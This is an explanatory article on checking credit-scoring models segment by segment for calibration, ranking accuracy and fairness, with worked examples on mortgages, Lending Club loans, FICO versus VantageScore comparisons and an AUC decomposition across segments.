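# Checking bank credit-scoring models segment by segment for reliability and fairness

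## How a credit-scoring model works and how its errors are counted

A credit-scoring model is a statistical model that ranks loan applicants or existing borrowers by how likely they are to default. Default means serious non-payment. Lenders define it differently, but a common definition is a payment 90 or more days late within a fixed period. Banks use the models to accept or refuse applicants, set interest rates, and decide how much money to hold against losses.

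Before a bank uses such a model, and periodically afterwards, people who did not build it check that it is sound and works as intended (model validation). A single error figure for the whole loan book is a weak check, because errors in one part can cancel errors in another or be hidden by a large number of ordinary loans. Validators therefore also measure errors separately for each segment of the loan book, such as a region, loan type or income band (subgroup performance decomposition). Mortgage lenders often segment by loan-to-value ratio, the loan amount divided by the value of the property that secures it. A $180,000 loan on a $200,000 house has a ratio of 90%. A bank may also look separately at borrowers with a thin file, a credit record with few accounts or a short history, so the model has little data on them. Where the data allow, it also compares protected groups, which are people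 who share a trait, such as race, sex or age, on which the law forbids lenders to discriminate.

### One application, from record to decision

*Scoring and Modeling*, a 2007 chapter for examiners of credit-card lending at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a US bank supervisor, describes the traditional method. A modeller collects a sample, normally at least 1,000 accounts that went well, at least 1,000 that went badly and about 750 applications that the bank turned down. The modeller looks for facts that separate the good accounts from the bad, such as earlier late payments or time with the current employer, and assigns points to each possible answer. A new applicant's score is the total of their points. The score only ranks applicants, so to estimate losses the bank has to convert it into a probability of default, a forecast between 0 and 1 of how likely the borrower is to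 default in the period.

Many newer models produce a probability directly. One is *CredWise* (Tiwari, 2026), an academic prototype that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. It uses 18 facts about each loan, including income, the ratio of debt to income, recent late payments and the share of card limits in use. In one example, the trees give an applicant a raw default probability of 0.9004, which a correction step fitted on earlier loans lowers to 0.6108. This is well above the cut-off, the probability at which an application goes from approved to rejected, which Tiwari set at 0.23. The system therefore marks the applicant as a future defaulter. A human reviewer still makes the decision in CredWise, but a fully automated lender would reject the application at this point.

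Management chooses the cut-off, since the data alone don't determine it. The FDIC chapter describes managers weighing the revenue from approving more people against the extra bad accounts that result.

### The two errors

A model with a cut-off can go wrong in two ways. It can flag somebody who would have repaid, or pass somebody who will default. Statisticians call the outcome a model looks for "positive", and in credit scoring that outcome is default, so a "false positive" is a good payer whom the model has marked as a bad risk. Tiwari's test on loans from 2018 gives these counts:

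| | Passed (forecast below 0.23) | Flagged (0.23 or above) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borrower repaid | 31,102 | 16,342 | 47,444 |
| Borrower defaulted | 3,118 | 5,749 | 8,867 |

The false-alarm rate is the share of good payers that the model flags (16,342 of 47,444, or 34.4%). The missed-default rate is the share of defaulters that it passes (3,118 of 8,867, or 35.2%). Each rate is a proportion of one row of the table, and it is easy to divide by the wrong total. Only 26% of the 22,091 loans in the "flagged" column defaulted, because good payers outnumber defaulters by more than five to one, so even a moderate false-alarm rate flags many people who paid.

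Accuracy, the share of all loans that the model classifies correctly, is nearly useless here. The CredWise model's accuracy is 65.4%, while a rule that approved everyone would reach 84.3% and identify no defaulters.

The errors also follow a pattern. Tiwari found that the wrongly flagged borrowers had, on average, larger loans, higher interest rates and more debt relative to income than the good payers the model passed. The missed defaulters generally had lower interest rates and less debt than the ones it caught. The model misclassifies borrowers who resemble the opposite group, so any segment with many such borrowers will have a higher error rate.

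The figures come from loans that Lending Club, an American online lender, issued in 2018, and the choice of loans affects how widely the figures apply. The FTC, the US consumer-protection agency, described the company's product in a legal complaint as unsecured personal loans, so no property secures them and there is no loan-to-value ratio to split by. Tiwari kept only loans that borrowers had fully repaid or that the lender had written off. *Posting Supplement No. 2689* (2018), a Lending Club notice to investors, lists one loan with a three-year term and one with a five-year term. The data file dates from 2019, so every 2018 loan in the test had ended ahead of schedule, because the borrower either repaid early or stopped paying.

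The 15.7% default rate in the table therefore covers only loans that finished early, and it could differ a good deal from the final rate for all loans of that year. In *Drift or Immaturity?*, Yin, Amoaba and colleagues (2026) trained default models on mortgage records that included unfinished loans, which they counted as good. The models underestimated the default rates of the six most recent years of loans by a median of 59–66%. Tiwari left unfinished loans out, so any error in the CredWise table may differ in size and direction.

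### Ranking and calibration

The two error rates depend on the cut-off. Raising it from 0.23 makes the model flag fewer good payers but miss more defaulters, and lowering it does the reverse. To judge a model without choosing a cut-off, analysts use the area under the curve (AUC). The curve plots the share of defaulters caught against the false-alarm rate at every possible cut-off.

The AUC has a simpler reading. Take every possible pair of one defaulter and one good payer; in the CredWise test there are about 421 million. Let *C* be the number of pairs in which the model gives the defaulter the higher risk, *D* the number in which it gives the good payer the higher risk, and *T* the number of ties. Then

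AUC = (*C* + ½*T*) / (*C* + *D* + *T*).

The AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random good payer, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. CredWise has an AUC of 0.7109, meaning it ranks about 71 in 100 such pairs correctly. Many banks prefer to report the same information as a Gini coefficient, which is 2 × AUC − 1 and runs from 0 for guessing to 1 for a perfect ranking. For CredWise it is 0.42.

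A model is calibrated if its forecast default rates match the observed ones. Among borrowers with a forecast of 10%, for example, about 10 in 100 should default. A model can rank borrowers well and still be poorly calibrated, because the AUC depends only on their order. The textbook chapter *Performance Metrics and Model Evaluation* gives the example of a mild recession in which a lender's default rate rises from 2% to 4%. If everyone's risk rises and the order of borrowers stays the same, the AUC does not change, but the forecasts are now half what they should be. The FDIC chapter describes a larger gap, in which a credit bureau's table predicts 1 bad account in 20 at a given score and the bank sees 5 in 20.

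In CredWise, for example, Tiwari gave defaults extra weight because they were scarce in the training data. This common technique also pushes the forecasts too high, so the model's ranking of borrowers was usable but its probabilities were poor. Its Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome (0 or 1), fell from 0.2157 to 0.1273 after the correction step, and lower is better. The AUC did not change, because the correction squeezes the forecasts without reordering them.

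That improvement looks less impressive beside a simple baseline. Forecasting 15.75% for every borrower, the average default rate in the test loans, gives a Brier score of 0.1327, only slightly worse than the corrected model's. This constant forecast matches the overall default rate exactly, but its AUC is 0.5, so it can't help a lender decide whom to refuse. *What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (2025) explains that part of the Brier score reflects how closely forecasts match observed rates and part reflects how widely they spread borrowers out. A validator has to measure the two separately to know which one is failing.

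### Approval gaps, error gaps and missing outcomes

Suppose a bank approves 80% of applicants from one group and 60% from another. If the second group is protected, lawyers and regulators often divide its approval rate by the first group's to get the adverse impact ratio, here 0.75. A bank can calculate approval rates from its own decisions, without waiting to see who repays. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) leaves them out of its analysis for this reason.

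A gap in approval rates between groups does not by itself show that the model is making mistakes, because it may simply reflect differences in creditworthiness (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, 2025). To find out whether the model wrongly rejects a larger share of good payers in one group, the bank needs each group's false-alarm rate, which requires knowing who would have repaid.

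Rejected applicants have no repayment record, so banks normally measure errors on approved loans only. The CredWise table partly avoids this problem, because Lending Club had lent to all 56,311 borrowers years before Tiwari's model flagged any of them. But it excludes applicants Lending Club refused.

In this invented example, a bank receives 1,000 applications from each of two regions, North and South. In each region, 900 applicants would repay and 100 would default. Among those who would repay, more have thin credit files in South than in North, and the model scores these thin-file applicants too low.

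| Invented figures | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, repaid | 760 | 570 |
| Approved, defaulted | 40 | 30 |
| Rejected, would have repaid | 140 | 330 |
| Rejected, would have defaulted | 60 | 70 |

The bank sees the first two rows. Its default rate is 5% in both regions, so the model seems to work equally well in each. But the actual false-alarm rates are 15.6% in North (140 out of 900) and 36.7% in South (330 out of 900). If the bank computed false alarms from its approved loans at the same cut-off, it would get zero in both regions, because the model passed everyone who got a loan. The bank can establish only a range from its records. In South, the false-alarm rate could be anywhere from 0, if every rejected applicant would have defaulted, to 41% (400 out of 970), if every one would have repaid.

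Comparing default rates among approved borrowers can also make a lender appear to apply different standards to different groups when it does not. Coots and colleagues imagine a lender that knows each applicant's risk exactly and approves everyone below 10%. If one group has more people at 8% or 9% and another has more at 2%, their default rates will differ even though both faced the same cutoff.

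Lenders often don't know the repayment outcomes of most of their applicants. The German bank in *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) accepted 4,000 of 9,780 applications for consumer credit and saw 169 defaults among them. It had declined the applicants it judged most likely to default, so the accepted group doesn't represent the rest. Mansouri (2026), in *Hidden Tails*, had known repayment outcomes for 53,367 of Lending Club's 390,644 applications from 2012. Nearly 181,000 of the applicants had recorded credit scores below 660, a range in which the company had made no loans.

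Mansouri then compared three models by the average size of their worst 5% of forecast errors. A model that gave defaults double weight ranked best on accepted loans but last in an estimate for all applicants. That estimate assumes that patterns among accepted borrowers extend to people quite unlike them, so it cannot establish which model is best, but it shows that the choice of model can depend on whether rejected applicants are included. Modellers often guess how rejected applicants would have behaved, which the industry calls reject inference, but the guesses rest on much the same assumption.

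### Why banks split the errors

Errors within segments matter partly because they lead the bank to misprice loans. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the model forecasts 4% default in two equally large segments whose true rates are 2% and 6%. The forecast is exactly right for the whole loan book. If the bank loses $6,000 on each default, it expects to lose $240 per loan but actually loses an average of $120 in one segment and $360 in the other. A price based on $240 overcharges the safer borrowers, who have reason to go to a competitor, and undercharges the riskier ones, who have reason to stay. Underpriced loans then make up a growing share of the book.

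Coots and colleagues found errors of this sort in 79,251 personal loans that a US online lending platform made in 2019. Loans to women earned the lender 9.1% a year and loans to men 8.3%. Loans to Black borrowers earned 7.7%, against 8.3% to 8.8% for White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. The platform withheld its risk score, so the researchers rebuilt a model from the same inputs, without race or gender. The rebuilt model slightly overestimated women's risk and underestimated Black borrowers' risk by a larger amount. Women therefore paid somewhat too much for their risk, and Black borrowers too little.

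The other reason is fairness to people who would have repaid. US law recognises disparate impact, in which a neutral rule falls harder on a protected group, whether or not anyone intended harm. According to Coots and colleagues, the only business reason courts have accepted for such a gap is creditworthiness, so a lender needs to know whether its model measures creditworthiness equally well for each group. Profits on existing loans cannot show this for applicants the lender refused. Coots and colleagues concede that a lender that turned away minority applicants at random and priced the remaining loans fairly would pass their profit test.

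## Splitting a mortgage model's errors by region, loan type, loan-to-value, income and score band

Sudjianto and Zhang (2024) call this segment-by-segment check performance decomposition. When they wrote, Agus Sudjianto worked at the software company H2O.ai and Aijun Zhang at the US bank Wells Fargo. *Model Validation Practice in Banking*, their paper, describes how banks checked models after US supervisors issued guidance on the subject in 2011.

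In their scheme, the validator examines the model's design and data, then compares its forecasts with what borrowers did, and keeps monitoring the model once it is in use. The comparison starts with performance decomposition. The validator splits the loans by chosen variables, such as loan type or credit score, and can also run a clustering algorithm to group similar borrowers. If the model performs poorly for a group, the validator looks for the variable and range of values where the errors concentrate.

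The next step is to find the cause of a segment's errors by comparing the model's results on training loans and new loans. A model that is too simple for the segment makes large errors on both, while one that has fitted noise does very well on the training loans and badly on new ones. Sudjianto and Zhang suggest adding terms to the simple model, limiting the complexity of the overfitted one, and sometimes building a separate model for the segment. Their section on decomposition gives no rule for deciding when a gap between segments is too large to be due to chance, and that decision is most of the practical difficulty.

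### What each split can reveal

A split by region can reveal local problems that the model's inputs leave out. If a town's largest employer closes, its residents will default more often than their credit records at application suggest, and a model trained on national data won't account for the closure. Region is also closely correlated with race in much of the United States, so a regional error can be a fairness problem.

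Loan type matters because payments on adjustable-rate mortgages rise with interest rates, while payments on fixed-rate mortgages stay the same. A model trained on data from years of falling rates will have few examples of adjustable-rate borrowers strained by rising payments.

With loan-to-value, the usual worry is high ratios. A borrower who owes 60% of the house's value and loses a job can sell the house and repay the loan, but at 95%, selling costs may use up all the borrower's equity. Default risk can therefore climb faster at high ratios than at low ones, and a model that adds the same number of points for each step in the ratio will miss this. Sudjianto and Zhang describe good forecasts at low ratios and errors at high ones as a typical finding.

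A model could work for middle earners but fail for people with low or high incomes. A single income figure taken at application describes a salaried worker fairly well, but someone living on commission much less well. Similarly, a model could be accurate for scores from 600 to 750 but unreliable below 500 and above 800, where risk may behave differently. Models can also be weak for combinations of segments, such as high loan-to-value with a low score, and some software searches for these combinations automatically.

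### A loan book whose errors cancel

A hypothetical bank has 50,000 mortgages. Its model forecasts that 2.0% will default within a year, and 2.0% do. The validator then splits the mortgages at a loan-to-value ratio of 80%.

| Invented figures | Loans | Defaults forecast | Defaults observed | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan-to-value up to 80% | 40,000 | 600 (1.5%) | 480 (1.2%) | −4.9 |
| Loan-to-value above 80% | 10,000 | 400 (4.0%) | 520 (5.2%) | +6.1 |
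| Whole book | 50,000 | 1,000 (2.0%) | 1,000 (2.0%) | 0 |

The model forecast 120 too many defaults among the safer loans and 120 too few among the riskier ones. It gives loan-to-value too little weight. It ranks loans with a loan-to-value above 80% as riskier, but it puts their default rate at 2.7 times that of the others, when the observed ratio was 4.3.

The z-score measures how surprising each gap would be if the forecasts were right. For a segment of *n* loans with forecast default rate *p* and *D* observed defaults,

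*z* = (*D* − *np*) / √(*np*(1 − *p*)).

The top of the fraction is the gap. The bottom is the standard deviation of the number of defaults, the amount by which it would typically stray from the forecast through chance alone. For the loans above 80% that is √(400 × 0.96), or 19.6 defaults, so a gap of 120 is 6.1 standard deviations. Chance produces a gap that large, in either direction, about once in a billion tries. (If forecasts differ from loan to loan, the validator adds up *p*(1 − *p*) over the individual loans, which gives a slightly smaller standard deviation.)

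### When defaults come together

The "once in a billion" probability is far too low because the formula assumes that borrowers default independently of one another. A recession or a fall in house prices pushes many borrowers into default at the same time.

The effect is large in real mortgages. Glowacki, Huff and Ludden (2025), in *“Lender choice” introduces a bias to default rates for mortgage underwriting*, studied 45.2 million loans that lenders had sold to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-backed companies that buy mortgages from US lenders. They counted a loan as a default if the borrower ever fell 90 days behind. By early 2025, 3.3% of the loans made in 2013 had defaulted, compared with 6.0% of those made in 2018, even though the 2018 loans had five fewer years to do so. The pandemic hit when the 2018 loans were young. Each year had more than three million loans, so if borrowers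 had defaulted independently and with equal risk, the two rates would have differed by only a few hundredths of a percentage point. The 2018 borrowers' credit scores were nine points lower on average, which is far too little to explain a near doubling.

Suppose the true default rate for the invented bank's loans above 80% averages 4% but varies from year to year with a standard deviation of one percentage point. On 10,000 loans, that is a standard deviation of 100 defaults. Adding this variance to the binomial variance of 383 raises the standard deviation of the yearly count to √(383 + 10,000), or about 102, and the z-score drops from 6.1 to 1.2. Only more years of data would help much, because the yearly variation affects all the loans in a segment together, however many there are.

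The validator can still learn something from one year, because the model's errors in the two segments went in opposite directions. A general downturn cannot explain that pattern. If a bad year had raised all default rates by 30%, the safer segment would have had about 780 defaults instead of 480. A fall in house prices might explain it, since it hurts borrowers with little equity most. To rule that out, the validator would need to see the same pattern in years when prices rose.

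### Small segments and many tests

One of the invented bank's regions has only 400 loans. The model forecasts 8 defaults there, but 13 occur. The standard deviation is 2.8, so *z* is about 1.8. In a one-sided test for too many defaults, a *z* above 1.645 is significant at the 5% level, so the model fails the test in this region.

However, the z-score relies on a bell curve, which counts this small don't follow closely. The exact binomial probability of 13 or more defaults when 8 are expected is 6.2%, so the region passes by that calculation.

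The European Central Bank supervises the largest banks in the euro area and asks those that set their capital with their own models to report the Jeffreys test, which copes better with small counts. The test starts from a deliberately vague assumption about the true default rate, a Beta(½, ½) distribution. After *D* defaults among *n* loans, the distribution becomes Beta(*D* + ½, *n* − *D* + ½). The p-value is the probability, under this updated distribution, that the true rate is no higher than the forecast. For the region, the distribution is Beta(13.5, 387.5) and the probability of a true rate of 2% or less is about 4.5%. The test also works for a segment with no defaults, where the z-score can't be computed if a validator estimates the spread from the observed rate, because that spread is zero.

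Banks report the Jeffreys test for the whole portfolio and for each rating grade, a band of borrowers with similar forecast risk. A validator can also apply it to a region or a loan-to-value band. The test is one-sided because supervisors worry about banks that underestimate losses and hold too little capital. The invented bank's loans with loan-to-value ratios up to 80% would pass with a p-value close to 1, even though the bank is overcharging those borrowers, so a validator who cares about pricing has to test the other direction too. The Jeffreys test also assumes that borrowers default independently, and in a downturn it overstates the significance of forecast errors as much as the z-score does.

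Suppose the bank has 50 such regions and the model is right in all of them. The validator should still expect 2 or 3 to fail at the 5% level, and the chance of at least one failure is 92%. A report that lists only the failures will make a sound model look weak in a few places.

The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests. The validator then tests each region at 0.1%, which keeps the chance of any false alarm across all 50 below 5%. But this makes real problems in small segments hard to detect. A region with 8 forecast defaults would need 19 to fail, and if its true default rate were 4%, double the forecast, the test would catch it only about one time in four. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict. The validator sorts the 50 p-values from smallest to largest, compares the *k*-th with 5% × *k*/50, finds the largest *k* whose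 p-value is below its limit, and flags that region and all those with smaller p-values. This limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged regions and flags more real problems for review.

The validator should count all the tests, including those for loan type, income and score band, and any the team ran and dropped. It also helps to treat a flag on a region as provisional and test the region again on next year's loans, because a region that failed by luck has only a 5% chance of failing again.

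### How precisely a segment's AUC can be measured

A segment's AUC is also an estimate, and its margin of error depends mostly on the number of defaults. For each defaulter, the model ranks some share of the good payers as safer, and the AUC is the average of those shares. A few thousand good payers are enough to estimate each share accurately, but with 50 defaulters there are still only 50 shares to average.

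The Hanley–McNeil approximation makes this precise. When good payers far outnumber defaulters, the standard error of an AUC of *A* is close to

√((2*A*²/(1 + *A*) − *A*²) / number of defaulters).

The number of loans has dropped out. For an AUC of 0.75 the full version of the formula, which keeps some small extra terms, gives these margins:

| Invented segment | Loans | Defaults | 95% margin around an AUC of 0.75 |
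|---|---|---|---|
| Small region | 400 | 13 | ±0.155 |
| Loan type A | 1,000 | 50 | ±0.080 |
| Loan type B | 10,000 | 50 | ±0.079 |
| Loan type C | 10,000 | 500 | ±0.025 |

Having ten times as many loans barely changes the margin of error if the number of defaults stays at 50. In the small region, a measured AUC of 0.75 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.60 (poor) to 0.90 (excellent). Low-risk segments have this problem even when they contain many loans. A bank with 10,000 loans to wealthy borrowers and a 0.1% default rate has only about 10 defaulters to learn from.

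### Why the AUC falls inside a score band

Even a precisely estimated AUC can be misleading when the validator splits borrowers by credit score or by anything closely related to it. In an invented example, four groups have 1,000 borrowers each, and the model's forecast for every group is exactly right.

| Invented group | True and forecast default rate | Defaulters | Good payers |
|---|---|---|---|
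| 1 | 1% | 10 | 990 |
| 2 | 2% | 20 | 980 |
| 3 | 8% | 80 | 920 |
| 4 | 16% | 160 | 840 |

The AUC is 0.753 over all 4,000 borrowers, 0.585 in the safer half (groups 1 and 2) and 0.595 in the riskier half. Every forecast is correct, but a validator who compared the AUC in each half with the overall figure would conclude that the model is weak in both.

The safer half has 30 defaulters and 1,970 good payers, which makes 59,100 pairs. The model correctly ranks the 19,800 pairs in which the defaulter comes from group 2 and the good payer from group 1. In another 29,500, both people come from the same group and tie, and each tie counts as half. The AUC is therefore (19,800 + 14,750) / 59,100, or 0.585. Over the whole book, more than half of all pairs match someone from the safer half with someone from the riskier half, and the model ranks 90% of those correctly. Splitting the book removes all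 these easy pairs. The AUC depends on how much the borrowers differ, and those inside a narrow band are alike by construction. Exact formulas exist for dividing the AUC into pairs within and between segments.

So a segment's AUC needs a better benchmark than the AUC of the whole book. Calibration is the most direct check, because a model with correct forecasts passes it in any segment, however narrow. The validator can also compare the observed AUC with the AUC the segment would have if the forecasts were right, as calculated in the table. In the safer half, an observed AUC of 0.58 would be fine, and 0.52 might point to a real weakness if the half had enough defaulters. The European Central Bank's reporting instructions instead call for comparing a model's current AUC with its AUC at the initial validation.

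The other good comparison is with a rival model scored on the same loans. Both models are tested on the same narrow range of borrowers and their errors tend to move together, so the validator can measure the difference between their AUCs more precisely than either AUC alone. But if one of the models was used to define the segment, the comparison favours the other. A public argument between two American score sellers has been largely about this bias.

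### FICO and VantageScore on the same mortgages

For about two decades US lenders used versions of a single credit score, Classic FICO, for loans they sold to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. In July 2025 the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which regulates both companies, accepted a competitor, VantageScore 4.0. FICO earns money from its scores, and the three main credit bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, own VantageScore. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac have published both scores for past loans, so outsiders can check each seller's claims.

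Glowacki and colleagues work for Milliman, an actuarial firm, and FICO has since commissioned other Milliman comparisons of the scores. In their 2025 paper, they sort the 45.2 million loans into the score bands that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac use to set risk fees. The last column gives each loan the higher of its two scores, on the assumption that lenders who could choose between the scores would use the one that gets the borrower a cheaper loan.

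| Score band | Loans by Classic FICO (millions) | Default rate | Loans by VantageScore (millions) | Default rate | Default rate by the higher score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300–639 | 0.64 | 13.6% | 0.91 | 14.9% | 18.3% |
| 640–659 | 1.03 | 11.3% | 1.03 | 10.8% | 14.7% |
| 660–679 | 1.73 | 9.0% | 1.57 | 9.0% | 11.8% |
| 680–699 | 2.97 | 7.1% | 2.61 | 7.1% | 9.5% |
| 700–719 | 4.01 | 5.5% | 3.86 | 5.4% | 7.2% |
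| 720–739 | 4.77 | 4.2% | 4.23 | 4.1% | 5.2% |
| 740–759 | 5.90 | 3.0% | 3.96 | 3.2% | 3.9% |
| 760–779 | 7.57 | 2.1% | 5.01 | 2.6% | 2.9% |
| 780–850 | 16.62 | 1.1% | 22.07 | 1.4% | 1.4% |

Default rates for the two scores match closely between 640 and 759. At the top of the scale, VantageScore's default rates are higher, partly because it places 22 million loans at 780 or above, while Classic FICO places fewer than 17 million there. A VantageScore of 780 is easier to get than a Classic FICO score of 780, so it indicates slightly more risk. This difference in calibration would cost money if Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac charged the same fee for a 780 on either scale.

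Multiplying the table's loan counts by its default rates gives the number of defaulters in each band. Comparing defaulters with non-defaulters across bands then gives a rough AUC of 0.72 for Classic FICO and 0.71 for VantageScore. The small gap may come entirely from the banding, since nearly half the loans fall in VantageScore's top band and count as tied.

The default rates in the last column are higher in every band, by about 30% on average, even though the loans and defaults are the same. Under Classic FICO, the 680–699 band has 2.97 million loans with a 7.1% default rate. When each loan takes its higher score, 1.78 million of them, with a default rate of 5.5%, move up into better bands. Another 0.62 million, with a rate of 9.3%, come up from lower bands. This exchange of safer loans for riskier ones raises the band's default rate to 9.5%. A validator who sees every segment get worse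 at once should check whether the bank has changed how it assigns loans to segments before attributing the change to the model.

The dispute over narrow bands began with a VantageScore white paper that compared the scores on borrowers with a Classic FICO of 720 or less. Researchers at the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, objected that this sample skewed the result. They argued in the opinion piece *FICO isn't the problem. A premature two-score system is* that the claimed differences disappear once the method is corrected. VantageScore (2025) replied that a stress test should focus on the borrowers most likely to default. A month later, it repeated the claim using a different method of combining the three bureaus' scores. On 2019 loans with a Classic FICO of 720 or less, it reported a Gini coefficient 40.8% higher than its rival's.

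The Milliman table shows how much of such a lead can come from the choice of sample. With only the five bands below 720, Classic FICO's rough AUC drops from 0.72 to 0.59 and its Gini coefficient from 0.43 to 0.18. A rival with a Gini 0.07 higher would lead by about 40% in that slice but by about 16% over all the loans. The slice also covers a narrower range of Classic FICO scores than of VantageScore scores, so Classic FICO loses more of its spread.

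FICO measured this second effect in a July 2025 white paper, using the K-S statistic. K-S is the largest gap, at any score, between the share of defaulters and the share of good payers who fall at or below that score, on a scale from 0 to 100. FICO took mortgages opened in 2016 and 2017 and reweighted them to look like Fannie Mae's loans, which have almost no Classic FICO scores below 620. Classic FICO's K-S fell from 52.0 to 44.3. The K-S of FICO's newer score, 10T, fell only from 57.0 to 52.7, widening its lead from 5.0 points to 8.3. FICO has an interest in explaining away a competitor's gains, but the experiment compares two of its own products, and the result is what we would expect mathematically from a narrow score band.

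VantageScore's defence has some merit, because lenders do need to know how a score performs on risky borrowers, but they can select those borrowers using something other than one of the competing scores. On all the loans, AEI put Classic FICO's Gini coefficient at 38.5% and VantageScore's at 37.0%. However, the lowest-scoring tenth under VantageScore contained 32.9% of the defaulters, compared with 32.0% under Classic FICO, and VantageScore estimates that this difference is worth billions of dollars. The company also points out that FICO has sponsored AEI events.

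First-time buyers are a cleaner segment for comparing scores, since the segment isn't defined by a score. *Analysis of FICO Score 10T and VantageScore 4.0 predictive power* (Glowacki, Huff and Nunez-Magana, July 2026), which FICO commissioned, compared the two scores on 46 million Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac loans. According to FICO's *The GSE Data Is Public*, 10T did better on all three standard measures in every year of loans, with a K-S about 5% higher outside the pandemic years and a lead of more than 10% among first-time buyers. FICO's sponsorship is a reason for caution, but the data are public and anyone can repeat the calculation. If anything, the selection of the loans puts 10T at a disadvantage. Lenders had screened them with Classic FICO, which is more similar to 10T than to VantageScore, so the screening should narrow the range of 10T scores more.

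According to FICO, VantageScore uses a person's mortgage history and so gives lower scores to people who have never had a mortgage. The split by loan-to-value fits that explanation. Milliman found in 2024 that VantageScore was on average 2.6% higher than Classic FICO for loans under 60% of the property's value and 0.8% lower for loans above 95%, where first-time buyers are common. But these gaps between scores don't show which score predicted defaults better at each ratio, and neither does the 2025 table, which is split by score band.

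Some analysts define the segment by disagreement between the two scores. Prosperity Now's *From Scores to Signals* (2026), a US nonprofit's report hosted on VantageScore's website, examines 111,726 Fannie Mae loans that Classic FICO placed at 740 or above and VantageScore placed below 660. Of these, 5.97% defaulted, against 2.81% of all loans with a Classic FICO score of 740 or above, and the report concludes that VantageScore had found risk that Classic FICO missed. But in Milliman's table, borrowers with VantageScores below 660 default at rates of 11% to 15%. The comparison is rough because the two analyses count defaults differently, but these borrowers' actual risk seems to lie between the levels the two scores imply. That is normal when an analyst selects cases where two imperfect measures differ sharply, and either score would look bad if the analyst checked only that one.

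Milliman's *Cracking the tape* (2026) found that only 51.8% of loans fall in the same fee band under FICO 10T and VantageScore. It also found that default rates fell as one score rose even when the other stayed the same, so a lender using both scores would forecast defaults better than a lender using only one.

The period over which an analyst counts defaults can distort any of these splits. FICO's *Analyzing the GSE Historical Data* (2026) warns against counting every default to date, because a loan from 2013 has had up to 12 years to default and a loan from 2023 only two. The 2025 Milliman table counts defaults that way. Milliman repeated the analysis for each year of loans and got consistent results, but a validator comparing two regions would need to do the same if one region's loans were older. A fixed window, such as the first 24 months of each loan, avoids the problem.

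Both companies also object that the data leave out refused applicants, but they draw opposite conclusions. FICO says the 620 floor understates Classic FICO's strength, by up to 15% in some cases. VantageScore's *Increasing Mortgage Access for the Creditworthy* (2026) says the data omit nearly 5 million creditworthy people whom only VantageScore's model would identify. FICO's objection is sound but limited to measurement. These data cannot test VantageScore's claim because it concerns people who never got a loan.

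## Splitting the AUC within and between segments: credit cards in Taiwan

An AUC measured inside one segment compares the segment's defaulters only with its own good payers. When a bank ranks all its applicants on one scale, the overall AUC also compares those defaulters with good payers in every other segment, so the segment AUCs don't average to the overall AUC. *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics* (Sudjianto and Liu, 2025) gives a formula that accounts for every pair of defaulter and good payer, both within and between segments.

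### The theorem and its proof

Let AUCᵢⱼ be the chance that the model gives a random defaulter from segment *i* a higher risk than a random good payer from segment *j*. Then

AUC = Σᵢ Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ × AUCᵢⱼ, where *w*ᵢⱼ = (defaulters in *i* × good payers in *j*) / (all defaulters × all good payers).

The proof is by counting. The overall AUC is the share of all defaulter–good payer pairs that the model ranks correctly. The defaulter and the good payer each belong to exactly one segment, so with *K* segments every pair falls into exactly one of *K* × *K* boxes. The weight *w*ᵢⱼ is the share of all pairs that fall into box (*i*, *j*), and AUCᵢⱼ is the share of those pairs that the model ranks correctly. Multiplying the two for each box and summing over all boxes gives the overall AUC.

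Sudjianto and Liu illustrate this with six made-up loans, three of which default. The forecasts are in brackets.

| | Good payer in segment 1 (0.4) | Good payers in segment 2 (0.7, 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Defaulters in segment 1 (0.9, 0.8) | 2 of 2 pairs correct | 4 of 4 correct |
| Defaulter in segment 2 (0.6) | 1 of 1 correct | 1 of 2 correct |

The model ranks 8 of the 9 pairs correctly, so the overall AUC is 8/9, or 0.889. Its only mistake is in segment 2, where it gives the defaulter a forecast of 0.6 and a good payer 0.7. The AUC is 1 inside segment 1 and 0.5 inside segment 2, which average to 0.75. The model ranks all five pairs that cross between segments correctly. The example only illustrates the arithmetic, because a segment with one defaulter and two good payers must have an AUC of 0, 0.5 or 1 unless forecasts tie.

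Kallus and Zhou (2019) proved the same formula for protected groups in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, before Sudjianto and Liu, who believed theirs was the first formal decomposition of this kind. The formula also appears in *Towards Model-Agnostic Post-Hoc Adjustment for Balancing Ranking Fairness and Algorithm Utility* (2020) and in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022), a paper on clinical models.

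### Who loses when a cross-segment AUC is low

If AUCᵢⱼ is low, the model often scores defaulters in segment *i* as safer than good payers in segment *j*. A bank with a single cut-off will then tend to approve some of *i*'s defaulters and reject some of *j*'s good payers, which is unfair to those good payers.

Sudjianto and Liu seem to reverse the meaning of a between-segment AUC in an illustration with three segments: young adults with short credit histories (1), middle-aged people with stable incomes (2) and seniors with irregular cash flows (3). The overall AUC is 0.90, but AUC₁₁ is 0.62, AUC₃₃ is 0.70 and AUC₃₁ is 0.60. By their definition, an AUC₃₁ of 0.60 means the model scores a senior defaulter as safer than a young good payer in 40% of pairs, so young good payers are at risk of unfair refusal. They conclude instead that seniors often score lower than young "positives" and may be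 unfairly denied credit. But in their Taiwan data "positive" means default, so a low score helps an applicant.

Their conclusion about seniors would hold if "positive" meant a borrower who repaid and a high score meant a good risk, although the comparison would then be with young "negatives". Kallus and Zhou use that convention. Switching conventions swaps *i* and *j*, so a validator who receives a grid of these figures needs to know which outcome the analyst called positive before deciding whom the model harms. The illustration also omits segment sizes, which affect the overall AUC. If all three segments had the same numbers of defaulters and good payers, those three low values alone would keep the overall AUC at 0.88 or below.

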